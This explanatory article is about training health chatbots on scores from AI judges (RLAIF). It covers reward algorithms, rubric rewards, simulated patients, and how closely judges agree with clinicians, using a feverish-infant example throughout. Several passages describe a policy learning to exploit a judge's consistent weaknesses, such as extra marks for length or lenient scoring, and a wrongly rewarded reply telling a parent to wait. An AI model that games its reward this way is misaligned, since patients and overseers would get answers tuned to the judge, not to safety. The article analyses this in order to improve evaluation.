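# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback in health communication: optimising a model against an unvalidated judge

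## Health messages, AI judges and training on their scores

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on scores that another language model, the judge, gives to its answers. Developers of health chatbots have adopted it because asking clinicians to rate the answers is slow and expensive. Training on the judge's scores should improve health messages if the scores reflect what makes a message good. If nobody has checked that they do, a rising score may mean that the answers are better, or only that they have more of whatever the judge scores highly.

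Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether she can give paracetamol to her seven-week-old, who has a temperature of 38.4°C but is feeding normally. The chatbot sends a kind, well-organised reply saying that fever is very common in young children and usually passes within one to four days, and that she should keep up the feeds and check on the baby during the night. This agrees with the general advice in *High temperature (fever) in children*, guidance for parents from the NHS, the British health service, but it is the wrong reply for this baby. Under the same guidance, parents should call 111, the urgent advice line, if a child under three months has a temperature of 38°C or higher, and should not give paracetamol before the age of two months. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, puts babies under three months with a temperature this high in a high-risk group for serious illness,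 while noting that some vaccinations cause fever at that age.

The judge then reads the question and the reply and returns a score. If its checklist includes an item on urgent referral, the reply should lose marks. Without that item, the reply could score highly for its warm tone and generally correct content. In an ordinary test, this mistake would only put a wrong number in a table, but training uses the score to update the chatbot, which makes similar replies more likely the next time a parent asks.

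### What a good health message does

Chatbot developers want models that can answer patients' questions, but also explain discharge notes, hold counselling conversations and write public health messages. A judge can check an explanation of a discharge note for contradictions with the note itself, but a counselling reply may have no single right version, and much of its value depends on how the other person takes it.

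Official definitions of health literacy suggest what all these messages have in common. *History of Health Literacy Definitions*, from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), records that government advisers proposed a definition under which society provides accurate information that people can easily find, understand and use in their decisions and actions. The definition of personal health literacy in ODPHP's *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030* also stresses the ability to use information, where earlier versions had stopped at understanding it. The World Health Organization's guidance for communicators, *Principle: Actionable*, goes into more detail about what use requires. It lists, among other things, whether people feel that a risk concerns them, know what to do about it and are confident that they can do it.

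A good message has to be accurate, make sense to the person reading it, and lead to suitable action. A reply to the worried parent can fail on any one of these alone. It can wrongly permit paracetamol. It can recommend "prompt assessment of neonatal pyrexia", which is sound advice that many parents would not understand and so would not follow. Or it can mention the 111 call only after eight paragraphs of reassurance, so that the parent decides to wait until morning.

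### How training on scores works

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular job (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, 2025). One way to fine-tune a model is to show it good answers to imitate. Another is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers. The model produces its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next word given everything so far.

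In the fever case, the policy might write eight different replies to the parent, and the judge scores each one. Suppose the replies that send the parent to 111 average 0.8 and those that recommend waiting average 0.5. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards the first group, and the process repeats for thousands of other questions. The algorithm uses only the scores. It doesn't take into account what happens to the baby, and NHS guidance affects training only if it has shaped the judge's scoring. If the judge reversed the two averages, the same procedure would train the policy just as efficiently to recommend waiting.

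### From human feedback to AI feedback

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to train programs for games and robotics, and developers later applied the idea to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards. RLHF typically took tens of thousands of human labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI* (2022). For harmlessness, they replaced the human labels with about ten written principles and asked a language model which of two answers better satisfied a principle. They kept human labels for helpfulness, so the first RLAIF system used both human and AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback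 on the same task in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They reported comparable performance and estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They also tried having the judge score answers directly during training, without a separate reward model.

Their tasks were summarising Reddit posts and general conversation. A lay rater can check a summary against the post and see what is missing. The parent at midnight has nothing comparable to check the chatbot's reply against, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to medicine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the substitution in terms of a question *x* and two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The probability that a human prefers *y*₁ is replaced by the probability that an AI does. Whether this works depends on how well the second probability matches the first,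 and on what training does with the mismatch.

In medicine the human raters are clinicians, and the main argument for using an AI judge is that it saves their time. *Artificial Authority*, a review from the Mayo Clinic (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes one project in which physicians took around ten minutes to assess a summary of a patient's records and the judge took 22 seconds. In another, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Reinforcement learning would require much more of their time. For example, eight answers to each of 4,000 questions make 32,000 answers, and at ten minutes each, assessing them all once would take more than 5,300 physician hours. Physicians also couldn't do this work in advance, because the policy generates the answers during training.

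### HealthBench, a test that became a reward

Much of the work on AI judges in health refers to HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025 to measure how well language models handle realistic health conversations. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed for judging the replies. Some of the conversations are with members of the public and others with health professionals. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the physicians came from 26 specialties and that the conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referral, seeking missing context, responding under uncertainty, and matching the reply to the user's level of expertise.

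The criteria for a conversation form a rubric, a weighted checklist. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation or harmful suggestions (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A rubric for the fever question might give eight points for telling the parent to seek urgent advice and subtract nine for recommending ibuprofen. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and assesses whether the reply meets that criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this judge unchanged to Google's AI-written search summaries, where the median summary had 12 criteria.

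This is much better than asking a model for an overall mark out of ten, because physicians decide what counts and the judge only checks whether it is there. But Liu and Liu point out that most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients, and that 85% are in English. The diseases covered reflect what people might ask a chatbot about more than how often the diseases occur, which is reasonable for testing a chatbot that answers the public.

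OpenAI built HealthBench for evaluation, and researchers soon turned rubrics of this kind into rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a judge's rubric scores to train a medical model, and some of its experiments used HealthBench questions for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 1,000. Because it is expensive to have physicians write a new rubric for every conversation, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones that a judge can apply to new questions, and used those as the reward.

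Training on a judge's scores requires more of the judge than evaluation does. An evaluation scores existing answers, and averaging over thousands of answers may partly cancel out occasional errors. Training uses the scores to change which answers the policy produces, so if the judge has a consistent weakness, the policy can learn to produce more answers that exploit it.

### When a judge is unvalidated

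Validation means showing that a judge measures what its users think it measures. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, treat this as something developers have to demonstrate, because the judge is a language model and has a language model's faults. They also warn against mistaking consistency for accuracy. If a judge gives the fever reply the same high score a hundred times, it is consistent, but the score is still wrong.

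A judge is unvalidated if nobody has shown that its verdicts track the intended quality for the task, the patients and the kind of answer a developer uses it on. Such a judge may still turn out to be excellent.

HealthBench shows why the second half of the definition matters. Its developers checked their judge against 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 answers, which anyone can compare with another judge's verdicts. But according to *Does the Citation Matter?*, those grades concern 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share. The check does not cover the great majority of the 48,562 criteria, which physicians wrote for single conversations. It also applied only to GPT-4.1. The main judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* is Qwen3-32B, from a different company. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025),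 the policy itself judges whether its answers meet the criteria. Each of these judges needs separate evidence, even where the rubric stays the same, and GPT-4.1 needs new evidence if it is used to score discharge-note explanations in Portuguese.

### From score to clinical outcome

Health communication matters because of its effect on people, but even a well-validated judge produces only a score. A message can be assessed at four stages: the judge's score, an expert's opinion, the patient's understanding and behaviour, and the clinical outcome, meaning a change in the patient's health or care. Each stage needs its own evidence, because a message can do well at one and fail at the next.

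Researchers can test whether the score matches expert opinion by having clinicians assess the same answers as the judge. This evidence is the easiest to get and by far the easiest to read too much into. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), who argue in *Position* for putting real treatment outcomes into medical AI, point out that agreement with clinicians has no strict relationship with the truth, since the judge and the clinicians can make the same mistake. HealthBench contains no ground truth other than clinicians' opinions. Kaul and Khurshid do accept that a majority of clinicians is usually closer to the truth than the average clinician, so expert opinion is useful evidence but not enough on its own.

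A clinician's approval does not establish how a patient will interpret the message. The clinician already knows why a temperature of 38.4°C matters at seven weeks, but a tired, frightened parent has to learn it from the reply. Researchers need to ask patients what they understood and, better, observe what they do. *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?* (Cox and Fritz, 2022), a guide to research on doctor–patient communication, distinguishes immediate effects, such as satisfaction and trust, from intermediate ones, such as following a treatment. Researchers can measure whether patients follow a treatment by questionnaire or, more objectively, by counting how often they fill their prescriptions. If a parent rates the chatbot's reply as clear and caring, that is evidence about her satisfaction but does not show whether she called 111.

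Communication seldom changes health directly. *Doctor competencies, patient expectations and healthcare context* (Campos, Olivo and colleagues, 2026) adopts a model in which it works mostly through trust, satisfaction and behaviour. Whether behaviour then improves health depends largely on things other than the message. WHO's *Evaluate complex campaigns* gives the example of measles vaccination, where a campaign can tell families where the clinic is and make them more willing to go, but cannot supply the vaccine or provide transport. The feverish baby's recovery likewise depends on what the parent does after reading the reply, how soon a doctor sees the child, and what is causing the fever. Some babies would recover even after the bad reply, so a single good outcome reveals little about the message. Researchers need to compare many patients and carefully control for everything else that affects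 their health.

Kaul and Khurshid compare today's medical AI with clinical trials before the 1990s reforms, when researchers had come to focus on surrogate endpoints, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, and neglected outcomes like deaths from heart disease. An AI judge's score is a less direct surrogate than a laboratory value, which is at least a measurement of the patient.

However, not every quality of a health message has to be shown to improve health outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final authority on empathy and social norms, and Cox and Fritz report an ongoing disagreement over whether patient-centred communication needs any justification beyond itself. A developer who claims only that a chatbot has become kinder can reasonably rely on what patients report, but a claim that it makes feverish babies safer needs evidence about the babies' health.

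## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A training algorithm needs a number for each reply. Developers can get one by asking a judge to score the reply, pick the better of two replies, or check the reply against a rubric. They can also have a language model play the patient, and reward the chatbot according to how much the simulated patient has understood instead of using a judge's opinion. Each method passes different mistakes on to the chatbot. The damage a mistake does also depends on the algorithm that uses the numbers to update the chatbot.

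### From scores to an update

Many developers of health models use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of replies to the same question, the judge scores them, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each reply:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the reply more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Some older algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO saves memory by doing without a critic, and that it suits rewards whose ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

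Suppose the policy writes four replies to the parent of the feverish baby. With correct scores, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The right-hand columns show what happens if the judge overlooks the dangerous advice in the last reply and scores it 0.6 instead of 0.4.

| Reply | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her to 111 at once and explains why | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.8 | +1.73 |
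| Sends her to 111 after long reassurance | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.58 |
| Sends her to 111 in language she may not follow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.58 |
| Recommends waiting | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.6 | −0.58 |

One misjudged reply changes the signal for all four. The best reply still ranks highest, so this update is not disastrous, but the algorithm now discourages the two clumsy, safe replies exactly as strongly as the dangerous one.

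The formula cancels errors that affect every reply equally. If the judge scores every reply 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Errors that differ between replies to the same question, such as extra marks for length, still affect the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences were. Scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 give the same advantages as 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. When four replies are about equally good, small random variations in the judge's scores can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

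If all four replies get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the question. Ahmadi and colleagues designed their rewards partly to avoid this. They gave partial credit for the criteria a reply met, because an all-or-nothing reward would often have given all four replies zero, and they left out questions with very few criteria.

### Asking the judge for a score

The simplest source of a reward is a score out of ten. Lee, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *PromptSense*, used such scores to train a mental health chatbot. They fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 2,612 counselling exchanges, then refined it using scores from Mistral-7B, another small open model. They instructed this judge to act as an expert evaluator of therapists' responses and rate each reply from 1 to 10 for empathy, helpfulness, clarity, relevance and safety, without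 giving reasons.

For four of these qualities, the prompt includes a question that explains what to look for. The question for empathy, for example, is whether the response acknowledges and validates the user's feelings. Safety, the quality that matters most when a user is in crisis, has only a heading in the published prompt. The researchers define safety in their list of evaluation measures as avoiding harmful, dismissive or risky advice, but the prompt as printed doesn't give the judge this definition.

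Training on these scores barely changed the model's ratings. On 418 test conversations, Mistral-7B gave the original model an average of 9.12 out of 10. The average fell to 9.08 after fine-tuning on the counselling exchanges and returned to 9.12 after RLAIF. Two other judges also rated the final model within 0.03 points of the original. Adding an automatic estimate of the user's emotional state to the original model's prompt, without further training, raised scores more, by around 0.1 points. Training may have added little partly because the judge already rated the original model so highly. Lee and colleagues call for more sensitive measures because all their average scores fell between 8.36 and 9.28.

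The paper reports no comparison of the judge's scores with ratings by therapists or patients, and it leaves evaluation by mental health professionals to future work. Using three judges doesn't replace that comparison. One of the two additional judges comes from the same company as Mistral-7B, and all three could be wrong in the same way about what a comforting reply looks like.

### Learning from the judge's choices

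A score out of ten depends on how the judge uses the scale. Developers can avoid this by having the judge choose the better of two replies and training a reward model on those choices.

Google used this method for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that holds medical consultations by text. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) extended AMIE from diagnosis to managing an illness over several visits. One part talks to the patient and another writes the treatment plan. The researchers built the first part on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. After the initial fine-tuning, they updated it with scores from a reward model, also built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using prompts mostly from 13,104 partial consultations. They had trained the reward model on preferences from both clinicians and a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

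| Material compared | Pairs with human preferences | Pairs rated by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a consultation | 470 | 2,184 |
| Cardiology recommendations | 1,473 | – |
| Breast cancer recommendations | 100 | – |
| Explanations of medical exam answers | – | 191 |
| Summaries of health records | – | 65 |

There were 2,043 human pairs and 2,440 from Gemini, but a human rater chose between two AI responses in only 470 of the human pairs. The rest covered cardiology and breast cancer. Each set a recommendation from AMIE against one from a human expert, and the researchers counted the expert's as better by default. In cardiology they first rewrote AMIE's recommendations in the experts' shorter style, which made it harder for the reward model to tell the two apart by length alone. Gemini supplied more than four-fifths of the comparisons for the consultation itself, which is the part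 a patient sees.

The reward model learns from a mixture of clinicians' and Gemini's preferences and returns a single number, so developers can't tell which source a score reflects. The reward model can also make its own mistakes, because it has to generalise from about 4,500 pairs to every response the dialogue model produces in training.

Palepu and colleagues list the size and source of each set of preferences used for the reward model, but give no rate of agreement between Gemini and the clinicians. Some relevant evidence comes from another part of the project. To choose a design for the component that writes treatment plans, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the component's plans with plans written by people. Gemini preferred the generated plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the quality being judged. The researchers regard this as a known bias of automatic evaluators,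 though some of the generated plans may have been better. These comparisons were not used as rewards, but the same model supplied most of the preferences about consultations.

In a blinded study of 100 simulated cases with actors as patients, specialist physicians judged the finished AMIE system's management reasoning to be no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians. This is good evidence about AMIE as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

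Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model. For each question, it takes an accepted and a rejected answer and makes the accepted one more probable relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference point. DPO is simpler to run because developers can collect all the pairs in advance and have one fewer model to train. Each of the judge's choices also acts directly on the policy.

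Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, some of the earliest work on RLAIF for medical conversations. The two main obstacles they named were the unreliability of automatic evaluation and the difficulty of capturing doctors' preferences in a prompt, since a good doctor's approach varies with the patient's condition. Other developers were already using GPT-4 to assess medical replies, even though, according to Dou and colleagues, its preferences differed markedly from those of physicians.

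They tested what this difference does in training. GPT-4 chose the better response in pairs drawn from a set of 4,000, and they used DPO to train a model on its choices. The model then interviewed simulated patients in 72 cases. GPT-4 played the patients from scripts, with instructions to reveal nothing until the doctor asked, and the researchers marked the interviews by hand against checklists. Training on GPT-4's choices raised the model's score for recommending the right tests from 26.3 to 42.2 and its score for diagnosis from 39.1 to 44.2, but lowered its score for finding out the patient's main symptoms from 10.8 to 6.6. The model had become worse at asking questions, which is a serious fault in a chatbot whose users don't know which symptoms are important.

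Better instructions for the judge changed the result. The researchers drew a flowchart of a consultation, turned it into rules such as verifying the patient's condition before making a diagnosis, and had GPT-4 score the responses against them. A model trained on the resulting preferences scored 24.1 for symptoms and 56.7 for diagnosis. In a third version, GPT-4 first wrote a plan for each patient, and the judge then chose the response that fitted the plan. The scores rose to 32.1 and 67.5, although this version also added new responses where neither of the original two was good enough. Marking the interviews by hand tests the judge only indirectly, through the model it helped to train, but it revealed a weakness that having GPT-4 rate the replies could easily have missed.

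### Scoring against a rubric

The rules in the flowchart were the same for every patient. A rubric can be specific to one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy then writes 16 answers to the question, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

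reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight puts questions with long and short rubrics on the same scale. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

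A short rubric for the fever question might have one criterion of each kind. The reply should tell the parent to call 111 (1.0), advise against paracetamol at this age (0.7), acknowledge her worry (0.3) and avoid suggesting that she can wait (0.9), for a total of 2.9 points. A kind reply that tells her to call 111 but omits the paracetamol advice earns 2.2 points, for a reward of 0.76. A kind reply that recommends waiting instead of calling 111 and omits the paracetamol advice earns 0.3 points, for a reward of 0.10. If the judge wrongly credits this second reply with avoiding the pitfall, its reward rises to 0.41. Splitting the judgement into small questions makes each one easier to answer, but a single wrong answer can still change the reward substantially.

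The judge can also use the same rubric to give one overall score, reading the answer alongside the full list of criteria and returning a rating from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, this worked better overall than adding up the points. A sum lets developers see which criterion earned which points, but somebody has to choose the weights, and points for minor strengths can offset a serious omission. A judge that gives an overall rating could treat a missed emergency as disqualifying, but developers would have no direct way to see whether it had.

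Both kinds of rubric reward compare well with a plain score. The best version improved the HealthBench result by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training on a 1–10 score without a rubric. One experiment trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
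| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were about as useful as the physicians' own when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, they were hardly better than showing the judge the reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the medical knowledge in the reference answer, which reaches the judge through the rubric.

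The researchers also tested whether judges could recognise a better answer. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had another model, OpenAI's o3, make each one worse, for instance by removing a warning or making the advice vague. A judge was correct if it scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size, and the smallest judges gained the most. Most developers report less validation than this, but picking out a deliberately spoiled answer is probably easier than ranking 16 attempts by the same policy. The researchers also screened the spoiled answers to make sure they contained no dangerous advice, so the test can't show whether a judge would catch the reply that tells the parent to wait.

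The gains warrant caution for two more reasons. GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and scored the trained models on HealthBench, so if it tended to accept vague answers as meeting a criterion, that would raise both the rewards and the scores. The main training set of 20,166 medical questions is also only loosely related to health communication. Half the questions are about diagnosis, and the published example is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. However, the method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where the judge's preferences matter much less.

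Ahmadi and colleagues trained a larger model on the heart-related part of the same question set, using a judge that marked each criterion as pass or fail. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502, close to that of a much larger model. An independent clinician rated 61% of the trained model's responses clinically acceptable, 63% ready for patients and fewer than 2% unsafe. These ratings are useful evidence because they were not part of the training, but they leave more than a third of the responses unready for patients. The judge and the clinician can also approve similar percentages of responses while disagreeing about which ones to approve.

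Health-SCORE, from Yang and colleagues, replaces the separate rubrics with 29 general criteria. For each question, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5, and the system keeps the most relevant, 11.5 on average. An answer gets +1 for each desirable criterion it meets, −1 for each undesirable one, such as giving potentially harmful advice, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores. All the criteria count equally, so a missed emergency lowers the reward no more than a badly formatted note does. The GRPO update also penalises drift from the original model, which limits how far any reward, right or wrong, can move the policy.

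Selecting the relevant criteria for each question was essential. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 on HealthBench's health data tasks with this selection, and only 0.051 when the system used all 29 criteria every time. Using them all hurts because some criteria fit only certain questions. One asks for a combination therapy and another for the format of a clinical note, and rewarding either would make an answer to a worried parent worse. With selection, Health-SCORE did better than rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question (0.321) and a single general instruction to be helpful (0.278). It was also competitive with training on the physicians' own rubrics.

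In the published example, the models had to rewrite a short account of a child's ear infection as a clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model kept to the facts and wrote a much shorter note, which is an improvement that matters in practice. However, the scores for communication quality were about the same whichever reward the researchers used. Most of the gain came from accuracy, completeness and following instructions.

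Yang and colleagues had two experts review 500 of the decisions about which HealthBench criteria belonged together, and the experts agreed on 95% of them. The automatic selection of criteria matched the physicians' choices 83% of the time. In the final test, GPT-4.1 judged the trained models against the physicians' original rubrics, not the criteria used as rewards. As evidence of the judge's accuracy, the researchers rely on HealthBench's comparison with physicians, which did not cover the 29 condensed criteria. Some of these are much broader than the physicians' own, and one covers whether a response contains only correct information and is complete enough to be helpful and safe.

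### Rewarding a simulated patient's understanding

Scores, preferences and rubrics all reward the chatbot for what it writes. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) tried to reward it for what the listener learns. Their NoteAid-Chatbot explains hospital discharge notes, which tell patients what was wrong with them, which medicines to take and when to come back. The researchers chose a three-billion-parameter model with mobile devices in mind.

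GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,000 fictional discharge notes, multiple-choice questions about each one, and example conversations between an educator and a patient. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on conversations about 8,000 of the notes and used the rest for reinforcement learning and testing. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot explains a note to a patient played by GPT-4o-mini, in a conversation of up to 20 turns. The simulated patient then takes a quiz of 5 to 10 questions with three options each, and the reward is the proportion of correct answers. The Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm uses this reward to update the chatbot.

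This design is attractive because the quiz has an answer key. Nobody has to decide whether an explanation was clear, because an unclear one should lead to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning made the chatbot's messages shorter and slightly lowered their estimated reading level, from US school grade 7.6 to 7.2. The original model had written at grade 10.8. Jang and colleagues suggest that the messages became shorter because unnecessary information lowered the simulated patient's score.

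But GPT-4o-mini, which plays the patient, can follow long sentences and medical terms that would confuse many people, and it might answer some of the questions from general medical knowledge, without any help from the chatbot. It also wrote the notes and the quizzes. A reward based on its understanding may do little to train the chatbot to write for somebody who is ill, tired or unused to medical language. Some of the trained chatbot's published messages are hard to read, including one that joins its words with hyphens and ends "cautious-is-vital-right-now!?"

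The quiz can also miss errors in the conversation. Jang and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a simulated patient a doctor had previously prescribed methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and asked why it was missing from the medication list. The note mentioned methadone, an opioid with a similar name, but not methotrexate. The simulated patient went along with the error and said it remembered stopping the drug because of side effects. The quiz would lower the reward for this only if one of its questions covered the error.

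The researchers then tried the chatbot on people. Thirteen students played patients and spent 15 minutes in a text conversation about a real discharge note that they could not see. Five talked to another student with no medical expertise, four to the chatbot and four to an expert, and none of them knew in advance who or what the educator was. Afterwards they took a comprehension test. Doctoral students in computer science had written the questions, and two nursing professors and a doctor had reviewed them. (The method section and the results tables label the groups differently; the figures below follow the tables, which match the discussion of the results.)

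| Educator | Participants | Health literacy score before the session | Comprehension score | Said the educator felt human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert student | 5 | 33.2 | 0.650 | 4 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 34.25 | 0.719 | 1 |
| Expert | 4 | 35.75 | 0.750 | 3 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot taught people better than non-experts did. The numbers are too small to support this, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not run their planned statistical test. On a quiz of 8 to 10 questions, the chatbot's group and the students' group differed by less than one question per person. The groups also rank in the same order on comprehension as they did on health literacy before the session, so the chatbot's group may have started with a small advantage. Nobody talked to the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding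 a simulated patient's understanding improved real people's understanding.

GPT-4o-mini played the patient and also rated the chatbot's conversations for qualities such as building a relationship and responding to emotions. The researchers compared its ratings of one conversation with an expert's. The two gave the same mark out of five on three of six qualities, differed by one point on two, and differed by two points on responding to emotions, where the expert gave the higher mark. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate the finished chatbot, not to determine the reward. The simulated patient's answers did determine the reward, but Jang and colleagues report no comparison with what real patients understood from the same conversations. They accept that the simulated patient may not behave like a real one. Two other medical systems, Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL, also use simulated patients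 in training.

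## How closely AI judges agree with clinicians and patients

Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with an expert's on a single conversation. Other studies have compared AI judges with clinicians on hundreds or thousands of answers, with results ranging from almost no relationship to agreement on more than nine answers in ten. The results vary partly because some tasks are easier than others, such as checking a summary against a patient's records rather than rating empathy, and partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways.

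### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the clinician give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose clinicians review 100 replies to worried parents and find 10 of them unsafe. A judge that approves all 100 agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time but misses every unsafe reply.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance:

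kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the example it is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, but kappa was only 0.512 because they would have agreed on about half the items by chance.

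HealthBench's developers used another measure, macro F1, which is the average of the judge's F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each score combines how many of the true cases the judge finds with how often it is correct when it gives that verdict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore agree with about 77% of their verdicts, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

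For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether the judge gives higher scores to the answers that clinicians score higher. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A judge that always scores two points above the clinicians correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters and random error. Some versions of the ICC count the two-point gap as disagreement and others ignore it. The same value, such as 0.5, therefore means something different for kappa, correlation and the ICC.

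All of these compare the judge with somebody else. Comparing a judge with itself, or with other judges, gives a much more flattering picture. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges and six Rwandan clinicians rate responses to questions from community health workers. They used a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

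| Raters compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The same judge on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

These judges agreed fairly well with one another and applied similar standards for a good response, but those standards differed somewhat from the clinicians'. A developer who checked one judge against another would therefore learn little about whether either matched the clinicians.

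### Leniency in rating public health messages

*LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges of written health messages about antimicrobial resistance. This resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes stop responding to the drugs used against them. Language models had written the messages in English and Italian for an earlier study, in which three experts rated them. The researchers asked each judge to score every message from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

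The median total was 16 out of 25 from the experts, 18 from Claude and Gemini, and 19 from ChatGPT. Part of the gap came from the lowest mark, 1, which the experts gave in 11.7% of their ratings, ChatGPT in 1.4%, and Claude and Gemini in none.

The judges were more lenient about some things than others. The table shows each judge's odds of giving a higher mark, relative to the experts' odds. Figures above 1 mean the judge was more lenient than the experts, and figures below 1 mean it was stricter.

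| Quality | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information | 10.22 | 2.37 | 12.38 |
| Quality of information | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.79 (no clear difference) |
| Persuasiveness | 45.51 | 67.40 | 0.79 (no clear difference) |
| Contribution to tackling resistance | 47.27 | 83.35 | 65.59 |
| Overall quality | 2.22 | 27.46 | 7.95 |

Claude and Gemini rated the messages higher than the experts did for persuasiveness and lower for the quality of their information. All three judges were much more optimistic than the experts about how much the messages would help against resistance, a prediction that nobody can check by reading the text.

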